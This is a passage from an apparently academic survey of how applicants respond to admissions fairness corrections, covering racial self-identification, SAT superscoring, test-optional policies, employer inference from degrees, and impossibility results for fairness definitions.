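Families could also respond by applying for the scholarship. It wasn't automatic during these years, and many eligible families didn't apply. Typically 60 to 70 percent of students who reported incomes in the lowest two fifths had one. The number of scholarship students in the data rose by 12 percent in 2018, but families had applied before the government announced the quotas. It rose by another 5 percent in 2019 and 8 percent in 2020, while the number of other students fell slightly. The quotas may have caused some of this later growth. If so, and if the families were entitled to the money, the response brought the correction to more of the people it was meant for.

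### Changing the group one declares

Applicants usually report their own race when an admissions rule depends on it. *Incentives to Identify* (Antman and Duncan, 2015) tested whether people's answers respond to incentives by comparing how Americans described themselves in national surveys before and after states banned affirmative action. After a ban, people with ancestry from an underrepresented minority group became less likely to identify with that group. People with Asian ancestry became more likely to identify as Asian, possibly because they had feared before the ban that doing so would count against them.

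These survey answers had no bearing on admission, so few respondents can have been lying to win a seat. People of mixed ancestry can often describe themselves truthfully in more than one way, and a policy may affect which description they get used to. The findings still matter for measuring a correction, because if a ban makes some successful students stop identifying as Black, the recorded number of Black students falls even if the same people are admitted.

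Brazil has had to decide whose declarations of race to accept. The University of Brasília introduced a quota for Black applicants in 2004 and at first had a panel inspect applicants' photographs. In 2007, the panel accepted one identical twin as Black and rejected the other. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2013), in *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, found that the university's quotas led some people to misrepresent their race and others, especially those with the darkest skin, to consider themselves Black.

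Many Brazilian universities now use verification committees, which meet candidates for racial quotas and judge whether others would see them as Black or brown. The committees consider appearance, not ancestry, reasoning that discrimination in Brazil depends mostly on how a person looks. They can deter false claims without catching all of them. Suppose an applicant has a 20 percent chance of a seat in the general competition and a 60 percent chance under the quota if the committee accepts her false claim, and a rejected claim disqualifies her from both. If the committee catches at least two thirds of false claims, her chance under the quota falls to 20 percent or less, so she gains nothing by making one.

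The same penalty can deter honest applicants. Someone of mixed ancestry who is unsure how a committee will see her faces the same calculation as someone who is lying. If she believes she has only a 30 percent chance of being accepted as brown, she does better to stay out of the quota, even though it may have been meant for her. Letting rejected candidates return to the general competition would protect her, but it would also remove most of the risk of making a false claim.

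### When a response defeats a correction

A proxy for disadvantage is useful only while the two are correlated, and applicants who acquire the proxy without being disadvantaged can weaken that correlation. Suppose a selective school reserves 30 seats for a poor neighbourhood with 100 applicants, 90 of whom are disadvantaged. If all applicants have equal chances, disadvantaged students can expect 27 of the seats. If 50 better-off families then rent addresses there, that number falls to 18, or lower if the newcomers have higher scores. The school would still report 30 students admitted from the neighbourhood, so this figure would not reveal the change.

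How well a correction works depends most on who can easily acquire the proxy. A rich family can get an address on paper with little effort, so a rule based on address is easy to defeat. Spending four years at a weaker school is a much bigger sacrifice for such a family, because it has better schools to give up. Measuring a proxy over several years protects a correction because fewer people find it worthwhile to acquire the proxy, and those who do have to live with it for longer. But it also excludes people whose circumstances have only recently become difficult, such as a student whose parent lost a job last spring.

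Applicants' responses to a correction can do more good than the correction itself. When a low-income family claims a scholarship it was already entitled to, scholarship receipt becomes a more accurate proxy for low income. Students who study harder because admission has become more likely, as minority students in Texas did after race-conscious admissions returned, are better prepared whether or not they get in. A strong student who stays at her neighbourhood school because of a class-rank guarantee may help her classmates more than the guarantee does, though a classmate she pushes out of the top 10 percent loses the guarantee.

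## Retake rules and optional test scores

Even a student who can't change her address or school may be able to choose which test scores a college sees. Many colleges let applicants take the main American admissions tests, the SAT and ACT, several times and count only the best results. Others make scores optional. Either policy can serve as a correction, since retakes help students who had a bad test day and optional scores help students who couldn't get to a test. Applicants respond by retaking the test, studying less for the first attempt, or withholding a score.

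### The best sitting or the best sections

The SAT has a mathematics section and a verbal section, each scored from 200 to 800. Some colleges count the highest total from a single sitting. Others "superscore", which means they add an applicant's best mathematics score to her best verbal score, even if she earned them on different days.

Suppose a student is prepared well enough to average 600 in each section, and luck is equally likely to add or subtract 40 points in each. In March she gets 640 in mathematics and 560 in verbal, and in May she gets the reverse. Her total is 1200 both times, but her superscore is 1280. The table gives her average result across all possible combinations of good and bad luck.

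| Times she takes the test | Best single sitting | Superscore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1230 | 1240 |
| 3 | 1245 | 1260 |
| 4 | 1254 | 1270 |

The student who retakes the test in this example learns nothing between sittings, so her extra points come entirely from gaming under either rule. Superscoring adds more of them because it keeps a lucky mathematics score even if the verbal score from the same day was unlucky. An equally prepared student who can afford only one sitting averages 1200.

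Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, model how students respond to the two rules. Each student takes the test once or twice and decides how much to study each subject before each sitting. Studying costs poorer students more, and so does the second sitting itself, which takes fees, travel and perhaps a day off work. Superscoring widens the gap between students who retake the test and equally able students who can't. (The paper states this for any number of attempts, but it isn't always true. In the example above, a fifth attempt would add 5 points to the superscore and nearly 7 to the best sitting.)

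### Why superscoring weakens the first attempt

Studying for the first sitting raises the score a student submits if she doesn't retake the test. If she does retake it, the main benefit is that she has less to study later, because she keeps what she learned. The more likely she is to retake, the less reason she has to study for the first sitting.

Superscoring makes a retake more attractive because it cannot lower a student's score in any section. It can also make some early studying unnecessary. If she gets a lucky 640 in mathematics in March, she can stop studying mathematics and spend the spring on verbal. Under the single-sitting rule she has to keep studying both subjects, since a poor mathematics score in May would lower her May total. Ling and colleagues conclude that students study less for the first sitting under superscoring, and that the more a retake costs a student, the harder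 she studies the first time.

If every hour of study is equally burdensome, students study less overall under superscoring, and colleges see higher scores from less prepared applicants. If each additional hour is more burdensome than the last, students may study either more or less, because superscoring lets them focus on one subject at a time.

The main argument against the single-sitting rule, made by Ling and colleagues, is that it shuts out able students who would take the test if they could prepare for one subject at a time. Suppose studying *h* hours a week for a season costs a student the equivalent of $10 × *h*², and each of two subjects needs 10 hours a week for a season. Preparing for both at once costs her $4,000, but preparing for one after the other costs $2,000 in total. If a good score is worth $3,000 to her, she takes the test only if she can split the work. Ling and colleagues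 argue that superscoring produces a better class if it brings in enough students like her, but they don't estimate how many there are.

The argument also holds only if she forgets some mathematics between March and May. The model otherwise assumes that students keep everything they learn, in which case she could study mathematics for March and verbal for May, and be ready for both in May under either rule.

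### Three corrections for retaking

Ling and colleagues propose three ways to adjust superscores:

- An attempt correction subtracts the points that luck alone would add, on average, for the number of times the student sat the test. In the example above, that is 40 points for two sittings and 60 for three.
- A "variance tax" makes students submit every result and takes a weighted average of the better and the worse. With three quarters of the weight on the better one, totals of 1300 and 1200 count as 1275.
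- A contextual correction subtracts a different amount for each wealth group, so that the ablest students have about the same chance of admission in every group.

These policies were tested on 10,000 simulated students, based on the College Board's 2025 figures on SAT scores and family income. The college admits 500 students and aims to pick the most able applicants. Of the 500 most able, 5.0 percent come from the poorest of five wealth groups and 46.4 percent from the richest.

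| Rule | Ablest students rejected, poorest group | Ablest students rejected, richest group | Poorest group's share of seats | Richest group's share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single sitting | 76.0% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 52.8% |
| Superscore | 76.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 52.4% |
| Variance tax | 64.0% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Attempt correction | 52.0% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 51.0% |
| Contextual correction | 16.0% | 15.1% | 6.0% | 46.4% |

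Under superscoring, 95 percent of the richest group and 47 percent of the poorest retake the test. But the choice between the two standard rules makes little difference to the poorest group, which loses three quarters of its most able students under either one. The simulation therefore supports the view that unequal costs are the root problem more than it supports criticism of superscoring in particular.

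The percentages for the poorest group describe only 25 students, so the attempt correction prevents six rejections. In a wider set of simulations that varied the amount of luck and students' impatience, the poorest group's average rejection rate was 76 percent for the best single sitting, 68 for superscoring, 67 for the variance tax, 61 for the attempt correction and 25 for the contextual correction. Superscoring was, if anything, better for this group than the other standard rule, the best single sitting. Some of the gap in retaking comes from the simulation's assumption that access to a second sitting rises steeply with wealth.

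"Ablest" here means quickest to learn, not best prepared. A quick student who lacked the means to study may arrive knowing less than the applicant she displaces under the contextual correction. A college may want this, but it is a different aim from admitting the students who are ready for the course.

The simulation also leaves out some likely responses. Ling and colleagues applied the attempt correction to choices students had already made under ordinary superscoring, so the 52 percent figure doesn't account for students retaking the test less because they knew about the correction. They argue that the contextual correction leaves effort unchanged because it subtracts the same amount however hard a student works. That is true in their model, where every extra point is worth the same to a student. With a cut-off, the correction would change who has a reason to study, as a fixed bonus does.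 The variance tax results do include students' responses, but the tax also reduces credit for learning, so a student who raises her score from 1200 to 1300 by studying gets credit for only 1275.

### Why most students should reveal their scores

In theory, making scores optional makes little difference. Suppose a college receives many applications that look alike apart from the test, and their scores are spread evenly from 1000 to 1600. If nobody submitted a score, the college would assume 1300 for everyone, so everyone above 1300 would gain by submitting. The college would then assume that the rest averaged 1150, and everyone above 1150 would submit. This continues until only the students with the lowest scores have nothing to gain by submitting. Economists call this process "unraveling".

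Real applicants don't behave like this. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024) cites a report that fewer than half of those who applied early to American colleges in fall 2022 submitted scores.

### Students who couldn't take the test

Some applicants have no test score to submit. Liu and Garg (2021) note in *Test-optional Policies* that test-centre closures cancelled more than half of the SAT registrations for September 2020. Even in ordinary years, some students live far from a test centre.

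Suppose that 25 of every 100 applicants in the example couldn't take the test, and that their scores would have had the same spread as everyone else's. Unraveling now stops at 1200. Of the 75 students with scores, the 25 below 1200 withhold them, and their average is 1100. The 25 without scores would have averaged 1300. The college can't tell the two groups apart, so it treats all 50 as if they had scored 1200. On average, that is 100 points too high for the students who withheld a score and 100 points too low for those who couldn't take the test.

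Many colleges have promised not to penalize applicants who submit no score. Liu and Garg take this to mean that two students with the same file should have the same prospects whether or not they could take the test. They prove that a college that doesn't know who had access to the test can keep this promise only by ignoring scores. If it treated applicants without scores as well as those who submitted them, the submitters with the lowest scores would do better to withhold them. The average submitted score would then rise, the college would have to treat applicants without scores even better, and the submitters with the next lowest scores would withhold theirs too. Requiring everyone who takes the test to report the result doesn't help, because students who expect to do badly can skip it.

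If the college does know who had access, unraveling works again among those students and they all submit their scores. The others are still at a disadvantage. If the college admits everyone at 1400 or above, a third of the test-takers in the example get in, but the college can only assume a score of 1300 for each student without access, so it rejects them all.

Liu and Garg's remedy is to draw a score at random for each of these students from the scores of similar applicants, and admit those whose draw is high enough. A third of them then get in too. But those admitted would have averaged 1300 on the test, compared with 1500 for the admitted test-takers, and a student who would have scored 1550 has a one-in-three chance of a place she should have been certain to get. The college also has to find out who had access to the test. It could look at how many students at each high school took it,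 or ask applicants to declare that they couldn't, though some would have a reason to lie.

Ignoring scores for all applicants avoids these problems but discards information. According to *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020), doing so can improve every measure of the admitted class in some realistic settings and worsen every measure in others. The effect depends largely on which students the policy encourages to apply.

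### Colleges that would rather not know

A college can give little weight to a score it sees, so it is odd that any college would choose not to see scores. Dessein and colleagues attribute this choice to social pressure. In their model, the college is worse off whenever it admits someone the public would have rejected, or rejects someone the public would have admitted. The public judges each decision on the information the college had, and it understands that applicants who don't submit scores tend to have low ones.

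In one of their examples, fencers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the public would admit those above 50, and the college wants to admit all of them. If scores are compulsory, the college faces criticism for every fencer it admits with a score below 50. If scores are optional and the college admits every fencer who doesn't submit one, none of them submits a score. The public sees only a group that averages 50 and doesn't object.

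A college can also use optional scores to raise its standard without public objection. Suppose it wants applicants from New Jersey only if they score above 55, while the public would take anyone above 25. With compulsory scores, the college might compromise at 40. With optional scores, it can admit those who submit 50 or more and reject everyone who doesn't submit a score. Those who don't submit average 25, so again nobody complains.

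Optional testing therefore helps the groups that a college favours more than the public does, and hurts the groups it favours less. It works as a fairness correction only when the groups it helps are disadvantaged, and some groups that colleges favour, such as fencers, generally aren't. Dessein and colleagues also show that a ban on racial preferences can lead a college to switch from requiring scores to ignoring them.

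The college needs to be free to choose what score it assumes for applicants who don't submit one. If it promises to assume the average score for applicants with similar files, everyone below that average withholds their score. In the example with scores from 1000 to 1600, the college has to treat students who average 1150 as if they had scored 1300. Unless public pressure is strong, it may then do better to require scores. Dessein and colleagues use this result to discuss why a few colleges, including Dartmouth, went back to requiring them.

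Dessein and colleagues' theory is hard to test because a college has little reason to admit that it is avoiding criticism. Colleges also have simpler motives, such as raising the average score they can publish. Dessein and colleagues cite a review of pre-pandemic studies, which found that optional testing did little for diversity or the number of applications but may have improved colleges' rankings by raising that average.

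### The scores that Dartmouth never saw

Most applicants seem to understand that a low score can hurt them. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) examined applications to 50 American colleges for fall 2021 and found that students withheld low scores and disclosed high ones, taking into account their other qualifications and each college's selectivity. But students can misjudge what counts as low.

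Dartmouth College reads scores in context, so a 1400 from a high school where scores are low counts for more than a 1400 from a rich suburb. In *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*, Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 1,000 less-advantaged applicants a year had scores above 1400 and didn't let the college use them. Applicants counted as less advantaged if they would be the first in their family to attend college, lived in a neighbourhood with below-median income or went to one of the country's most disadvantaged high schools.

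*How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) extends the analysis with data from two test-optional years at Dartmouth, when 46 percent of applicants asked the college not to use their scores. Dartmouth had scores on file for about 5,000 of these 26,000 applicants anyway, because some had sent them before changing their minds. Admissions officers ignored those scores, but the researchers could use them to compare students with similar scores who had made different choices about submitting.

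Among less-advantaged applicants who scored 1420 or higher, 10.2 percent of those who submitted their scores were admitted, compared with 2.9 percent of those who didn't. Between 1450 and 1490, the rates were 7.4 and 2.0 percent. The difference in that range was much smaller for applicants whose parents attended college, at 3.6 percent with a score and 2.6 percent without. Sacerdote and colleagues think this is because the college already knew how to read transcripts from the schools that better-off applicants attend.

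Students had reason to withhold these scores. Dartmouth's published figures showed that its students' median score was 1520 and that three quarters had at least 1440, so a 1420 seemed likely to hurt an application. About half of applicants with scores from 1400 to 1440 submitted them, whatever their background. Yet in the years when everyone had to submit a score, Dartmouth admitted 8.0 percent of less-advantaged applicants in that band and 3.8 percent of the others. Unraveling can't work if students don't know how the college will interpret their scores.

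The comparison covers only Dartmouth, and it accounts for applicants' scores and backgrounds but not their grades or essays. Students who withheld a 1450 may have had weaker applications in other ways, which would explain part of the difference in admission rates. The small difference among better-off applicants suggests that weaker applications aren't the whole explanation.

If the estimates are right, about 70 more of the 1,000 students would have received offers each year had they all submitted their scores, at the expense of other applicants. Sacerdote and colleagues think that some disadvantaged students with lower scores did slightly better under the optional policy by withholding them. The study therefore shows that the policy hurt high scorers from poor backgrounds, but not whether disadvantaged students as a whole lost places. The policy didn't raise disadvantaged students' share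 of applicants, which was 24 percent when Dartmouth required scores and about 20 percent when it didn't.

FairTest, a group that campaigns against standardized tests, objected that the 2025 paper gives no count of the poor or minority students who withheld scores above 1400, and said there can't be many. The National Test Prep Association, which has a stake in testing, replied in *Response to FairTest's Critique of the Recent Sacerdote et al. Research* that the count matters less than how much each of these students stood to gain. The reply understates the evidence, since the 2024 report does estimate the number of less-advantaged students, though not by race.

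When some applicants withhold their scores, others may become more likely to do the same. At Columbia University, the median SAT score of admitted students was 1505 in 2019, before scores became optional. By 2023, only 61 percent of admitted students submitted a score, and their median was 1540, according to Leton (2026), in *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*. An applicant with 1510 would have been above the published median in 2019 and well below it in 2023. If she withholds her score and is admitted, the next published median is slightly higher than if she had submitted it.

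### Which colleges require scores now

In the 2021–22 season, 95 percent of the colleges that used the Common Application, a form shared by more than 900 colleges, did not require test scores. Most American colleges were still test-optional in late 2024, as Dessein and colleagues report, but the most selective ones have been reinstating requirements. By late 2026, at least eleven highly selective universities had restored a requirement or announced one: the eight members of the Ivy League, MIT, Johns Hopkins and Notre Dame. Columbia, the last of the Ivy League to do so, announced its requirement in June 2026, and Notre Dame followed in September. Both requirements start with the 2027–28 admissions cycle.

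The University of California, which doesn't consider test scores in admissions, is reconsidering that policy. More than 3,000 of its science and engineering faculty signed a letter in May asking it to do so because they were concerned about how well prepared their students are, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC's consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026).

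Requiring applicants to submit test scores stops them from withholding a score that would have helped them. It also makes retaking matter more, because an applicant who can afford only one sitting can no longer withhold a bad result.

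## What employers infer and what admission is worth

In the examples so far, a seat was worth a fixed amount, usually $40,000. Much of that value comes from the jobs graduates get, and employers hire partly on what they infer from a degree. If a college changes whom it admits, employers may draw different conclusions about its graduates. A correction can therefore change what a seat is worth as well as an applicant's chance of getting one.

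### From the entrance exam to the job

In *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2019) model students' path from the entrance exam to their first job. Each student has a "type", a number that measures how valuable she would be to an employer. Types follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and the curves differ in mean, spread or both. A student's exam score equals her type plus or minus some luck. The college admits everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, which can differ between groups.

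The college also chooses a grading policy. A grade is the student's type plus or minus some fresh luck. The college can make grades more accurate by assessing students more often, or report no grades.

An employer then estimates each graduate's type from her group, her grade and her admission. It knows the college's rules and how types are distributed in each group, but it doesn't see exam scores. It hires her if her estimated value covers the cost of employing her.

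Kannan and colleagues ask whether the college can achieve either of two goals. *Equal opportunity* means that students of the same type have the same chance of getting through college and into the job, whatever their group. *Irrelevance of group membership* means that the employer makes the same decision about any two graduates with the same grade, so it has no reason to consider their groups.

### Two students with the same grade

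Suppose types average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Luck in the exam and luck in grades also have standard deviations of 10. The college admits everyone who scores at least 60 on the exam, and one graduate from each group has a grade of 60.

The employer's estimate, rearranged from Kannan and colleagues' formula, is

*m* + (*v*/*s*) × *H*((*β* − *m*)/*s*)

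Here *m* is the estimate from group and grade alone, *v* is the variance that remains around it, *β* is the cut-off, and *s*² is the sum of *v* and the variance of luck in the exam. *H*(*x*) is the average of a standard normal variable among values above *x*. The second term is the amount the employer adds to *m* because the student passed the exam.

With these numbers, *m* is halfway between the group's average and the grade, so it is 60 for the graduate from group A and 55 for the graduate from group B. Passing the exam adds 3.3 points for the first graduate and 4.4 for the second, because the employer expected less of her. The final estimates are 63.3 and 59.4. If the employer hires anyone with an estimate of at least 62, only the graduate from group A gets the job. To be hired, a graduate needs a grade of about 57 if she is from group A and about 67 if she is from group B.

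Less accurate grades would give the group's average more weight in *m*. If luck in grades had a standard deviation of 20, that weight would rise from a half to four fifths. Employers also combine group and individual information this way in *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), which models graduates' wages in India.

### What the college can change

The table shows how the results change with the college's policy. The last two columns give the chance that an applicant of type 65 gets a job, counting both admission and hiring.

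| Policy | Exam score needed, A | Exam score needed, B | Grade needed, A | Grade needed, B | Chance of a job, A | Chance of a job, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off, grades reported | 60 | 60 | 57 | 67 | 55% | 30% |
| Lower cut-off for B, grades reported | 60 | 50 | 57 | 71 | 55% | 25% |
| Higher cut-off for B, grades reported | 60 | 74 | 57 | 57 | 55% | 14% |
| Same cut-off, no grades | 60 | 60 | None | No job | 69% | 0% |
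| Same high cut-off, no grades | 68 | 68 | None | None | 38% | 38% |

A single cut-off treats applicants of the same type equally in admissions, but the employer requires better grades from group B graduates. Lowering group B's cut-off makes this worse. Admission becomes weaker evidence of a high type, so the employer raises the required grade to 71. A strong group B applicant is then more likely to be admitted but less likely to get a job.

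To stop this employer from considering group, the college has to require a *higher* exam score from group B. Most corrections do the opposite. The higher requirement also cuts the strong applicant's chance of a job to 14 percent.

Only the last policy meets both goals. The cut-off is so high that graduates' average type is above 62 in both groups, at 68.4 in group A and 62.4 in group B. Without grades, the employer can't tell graduates from the same group apart, so it hires everyone. Kannan and colleagues prove that a high enough common cut-off always has this effect when the college reports no grades. The drawback is that the college has to be selective, and here it admits 29 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B.

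Withholding grades at a less selective college can be disastrous for group B. With a cut-off of 60, the group's graduates average 59.2, so the employer hires none of them, and a strong student has no grade to prove her ability.

### Why informative grades rule out both goals

With one employer whose hiring standard the college knows, different cut-offs can always make group membership irrelevant. Kannan and colleagues suspect that equal opportunity is generally impossible even then, but they don't prove it. They do prove that each goal is impossible, even by itself, when employers have a range of hiring standards or the college is unsure of the standard. The proof assumes that the groups' types differ, that exams and grades are informative but imperfect, and that a higher exam score never hurts an applicant. (Admitting nobody would technically satisfy equal opportunity.)

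Every employer in the range will ignore group only if graduates with the same grade have the same expected type in both groups, at every grade across some interval. This requires the admitted students in both groups to have the same distribution of types. No cut-off can produce this, because almost everyone with a very high type passes the exam, so admission barely changes the groups' relative numbers at the very top. Equal opportunity also fails, because with a range of employers it would require both groups to face the same grade requirements.

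The proof concerns exact equality, so a college might still come close to it. Under the policy in the table that sets a higher cut-off for group B, a second employer that wanted an estimated type of 70 would require only about two more points from group B than from group A. Kannan and colleagues leave open how well a college could do by aiming for approximate fairness. The conflict also differs from the one between fairness definitions in the COMPAS dispute, since here each goal can be unattainable even if the college gives up the other.

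Their model also assumes unbiased exams and grades. If the exam understated group B's ability, the group's successful applicants would be more able than their scores suggested, and a rational employer would take that into account. Real employers may not, since *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports that they don't fully adjust for how reliable information is.

### If students anticipate the employer

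Student types are fixed in this model. Students don't study harder to get in or learn anything at college, so only the employer responds. Kannan and colleagues defend this assumption as a description of the short run, before a new generation of students can change how it prepares.

If students do anticipate the employer's decision, admission is worth different amounts to the two groups. Suppose the job is worth $40,000 and the college uses the single cut-off of 60 with grades. Once admitted, a student of type 65 has a 79 percent chance of the job if she belongs to group A and a 43 percent chance if she belongs to group B. A seat is therefore worth about $32,000 to the first student and $17,000 to the second. If coaching costs $5,000 and raises a student's chance of admission by 20 percentage points without raising her type, it is worth $6,400 to the student in group A and $3,400 to the student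 in group B, so only the student in group A buys it.

Real learning also helps with grades, so its effect is more complicated. For a student of type 55, one more point of preparation raises the overall chance of a job by 2.7 percentage points in group A and 1.0 in group B. For a student of type 75, the figures are 2.0 and 3.7. The tougher grade requirement discourages weaker students in group B but gives the strongest more reason to work, as stiffer competition did in the contest models. If enough students respond, the group's average changes, and the employer's estimate changes with it. This is how a stereotype can confirm itself in Coate and Loury's model.

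Withholding grades from employers removes one of the reasons to work after admission. *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* examines MBA programmes at several leading business schools that tried this. Grades had less influence on the jobs students got, and students put about 4.9 percent less effort into a given course than comparable students elsewhere. They took harder courses and did more extracurricular activities, so some of the effort moved to other things an employer might notice.

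Letting students choose which grades to hide creates a different problem, because men may use the option more than women. During the pandemic, Boston University and a large public university in the Midwest let all undergraduates, on the same terms, convert a letter grade to a simple pass after seeing it. *The Gender Concealment Gap* (Exley, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) found that women were 8 to 9 percentage points less likely than men to hide a grade that would lower their average. Men's averages rose by 0.23 points at Boston University and 0.22 at the other university, about 50 percent more than the gains of 0.16 and 0.15 for women.

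Women may have expected employers to think worse of them for hiding a grade. In surveys by Exley and colleagues, people predicted that others would assume a woman's hidden grade was lower than a man's. In *Anticipated Gender Discrimination and Grade Disclosure*, Lepage, Li and Zafar (2022) linked students' expectations to their transcripts at a selective Midwestern university. Expected discrimination accounted for only 22 percent of the gender gap in grade disclosure in science, engineering, business and economics, and 14 percent in other fields.

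Students can also misread employers. In Peru, 92 percent of recipients of a selective scholarship for poor, talented students leave it off their résumés, according to Agüero, Galarza and Yamada (2023), in *(Incorrect) Perceived Returns and Strategic Behavior among Talented Low-Income College Graduates*. When the researchers sent employers fictitious applications, those that listed the scholarship got 20 percent more callbacks. An applicant who underestimates how much employers value an award will also underestimate the benefit of competing for it.

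### What a reserved seat was worth in Rio de Janeiro

In Kannan and colleagues' model a college only sorts students, so a correction can't help anyone learn more or meet useful people. Machado, Reyes and Riehl (2023), in *The direct and spillover effects of large-scale affirmative action*, studied a case where both were possible. From 2004, Rio de Janeiro State University reserved 45 percent of the places in each programme for low-income applicants who were Black, came from public high schools or belonged to other disadvantaged groups.

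Machado and colleagues measured the benefit to students admitted under the quotas by comparing applicants just above and just below the quota cut-offs in 24 programmes where the quotas usually filled. Enrolling raised hourly wages by 14 percent six to nine years after application. Monthly earnings rose by $110, or about $5,300 over those four years. After ten to thirteen years, the wage gain had shrunk to about 2 percent. The university charges no tuition, and these figures leave out that saving, so they understate what a seat was worth to a student who would otherwise have gone to a private college.

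Students at the quota cut-offs had entrance scores 1.5 standard deviations below those at the general cut-off, yet 64 percent of them graduated, compared with about 70 percent of the higher-scoring group. Enrolling didn't make quota students more likely to earn a degree, since most of those who narrowly missed a place graduated elsewhere. But it raised their chance of working at a firm that had hired other graduates of the programme from 48 to 62 percent. Such firms paid more, and Machado and colleagues estimate that access to them could explain nearly half of the early wage gain.

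The quotas also affected students who would have got in without them. Popular programmes such as law and medicine filled their quotas, while in some others quota students made up only 10 to 20 percent of the class. Machado and colleagues compared how the highest-scoring students' later wages changed in the two kinds of programme. In the programmes that filled their quotas, the share of quota students rose by 19 percentage points more than in the others, and top students' wages fell by 14 percent relative to the others. The loss persisted ten to thirteen years after application. Top-scoring Black and Indigenous students lost too, although there were only about 1,600 of them and the estimate is imprecise.

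The employer in Kannan and colleagues' model would produce that last result. In the model, lowering group B's cut-off reduced a strong group B member's chance of a job from 30 to 25 percent. But that employer could tell the groups apart, so it would have treated group A as before. Employer inference could explain the losses of white students in Rio only if employers judged the university's graduates partly as a single group.

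The losses also have other explanations. Scores on a national exit exam fell even among white students from private schools, which suggests that top students learned less. Machado and colleagues attribute about a third of the wage loss to reduced learning, a quarter to possible changes in who enrolled, and 10 to 17 percent to less valuable networks. Employers' lower opinion of the degree could account for some of the rest. It could also be part of the network effect, because a firm that stops recruiting at a university looks the same in the data as a classmate who has no job to recommend. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of employer inference.

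### Long-run effects of American bans

Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Banning Affirmative Action in US Higher Education*, studied what happened after Texas, California, Washington and Florida ended racial preferences at public universities between 1997 and 2001. Using census data on people aged 25 to 51, they compared those who turned 17 before a ban in their birth state with those who turned 17 after it. They then compared this difference with the change for the same racial group and sex in states without bans.

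| | White women | Black women | Hispanic women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College completion | Little change | Little change | Down 4 points | Little change |
| Earnings | Up 3.3% | Down 4.2%, uncertain | Down 8.1% | Up 2.6%, uncertain |

Employment among Hispanic women also fell, by 3.6 percentage points. White and Hispanic men saw little change in education or earnings. For Black men, the data are compatible with anything from a 2.7 percent loss of earnings to a 7.9 percent gain.

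Results also differed between states. Hispanic women's earnings fell relative to those of white women in the same state by 12.6 percent in California and 8.4 percent in Washington, but the estimate for Texas was slightly positive. Texas's guarantee of college admission based on class rank may have reduced the effect there, though Antman and colleagues don't establish the cause.

The effect on Hispanic women is too large to come only from those who lost places at selective universities. Earlier studies found that attending a state's flagship university raises earnings by 20 to 25 percent. At that rate, an average loss of 8.1 percent would mean that about a third or more of all Hispanic women born in these states had lost a flagship place, but far fewer ever attended one. Antman and colleagues suggest that the bans may have changed how many women expected to go to college or stayed in the workforce.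 Or something else may have changed in these states for the same cohorts, although the researchers found no sign of diverging trends before the bans.

This study can't isolate employer inference either. A ban could raise the pay of Black graduates who would have got in anyway, because employers would no longer discount their degrees. It could also raise pay by sending students to colleges where they were as well prepared as their classmates, an idea known as the "mismatch hypothesis". Either would fit the uncertain gain for Black men. Losing access to better colleges would lower pay, and the census figures show only the net result.

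### Testing employers' inferences directly

An experiment can hold teaching and networks constant. In *A Hidden Cost of Affirmative Action* (Avery, 2021), participants competed in a first round, with or without a correction that favoured women. Others, acting as employers, then decided whom to hire for a second round. Women who qualified under the correction were significantly less likely to be hired than women who qualified without it. Employers' lower estimates of these women's ability explained over 56 percent of the difference.

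The correction still left women better off overall, because more of them entered the first round and succeeded in it. Their gain would have been three times as large if employers had trusted the result equally.

Employers don't always discount an award reserved for a disadvantaged group. *Do Inclusive Education Policies Improve Employment Opportunities?* (Agüero, Galarza and Yamada, 2022) found that the Peruvian scholarship raised callbacks, but by much less in jobs and careers where the poor were under-represented. Recipients had to be both poor and high-achieving, so the award was evidence of both ability and disadvantage. A reserved university place may raise more doubt if employers know that its holder could have got in with a much lower score than other students needed.

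## Which definitions of fairness can hold together when applicants respond

If a smaller share of admitted students are qualified in group B than in group A, predictive parity fails, and an employer may trust a degree less when its holder comes from group B. The college could restore predictive parity by holding group B to a higher standard, but qualified students from group B would then have a worse chance of admission than qualified students from group A, which violates error-rate balance. The college has to choose between predictive parity and error-rate balance if base rates are fixed, but it can sometimes have both when applicants respond to the rule, usually by making something else unequal.

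### Why the definitions conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in 2016, and Chouldechova in 2017, proved that a rule generally can't meet both conditions when base rates differ. Let *T* be the chance that a qualified applicant gets in and *F* the chance that an unqualified one does. Then

odds that an admitted applicant is qualified = odds in the whole group × *T*/*F*

Error-rate balance makes the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, *T*/*F*, the same for both groups, so the odds among admitted students can match only if the odds in the groups as a whole match.

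In the earlier example with two groups of 100 applicants, the test passes 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones, so *T*/*F* is 4. Half of group A is qualified, so the odds that an applicant is qualified are one to one. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of four to one among the group's admitted students, which means 80 percent of them are qualified. A fifth of group B is qualified, so its odds start at one to four and become even among admitted students, of whom 50 percent are qualified.

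There are two ways out. One is equal base rates, and the other is a test that no unqualified applicant passes, since everyone admitted is then qualified. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, give a broader version that adds demographic parity and applies predictive parity to rejected applicants too. No rule can meet any two of the three conditions unless base rates are equal or the school makes no mistakes. (A lottery is an exception they don't list. It meets demographic parity and error-rate balance whatever the base rates.)

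To reach 80 percent in group B, the school would need a *T*/*F* of 16. A stricter test might pass 40 percent of the group's qualified applicants and 2.5 percent of its unqualified ones, which would admit 8 qualified applicants and 2 unqualified ones. But a qualified applicant from group B would then be half as likely to be admitted as one from group A.

### What changes when students can become qualified

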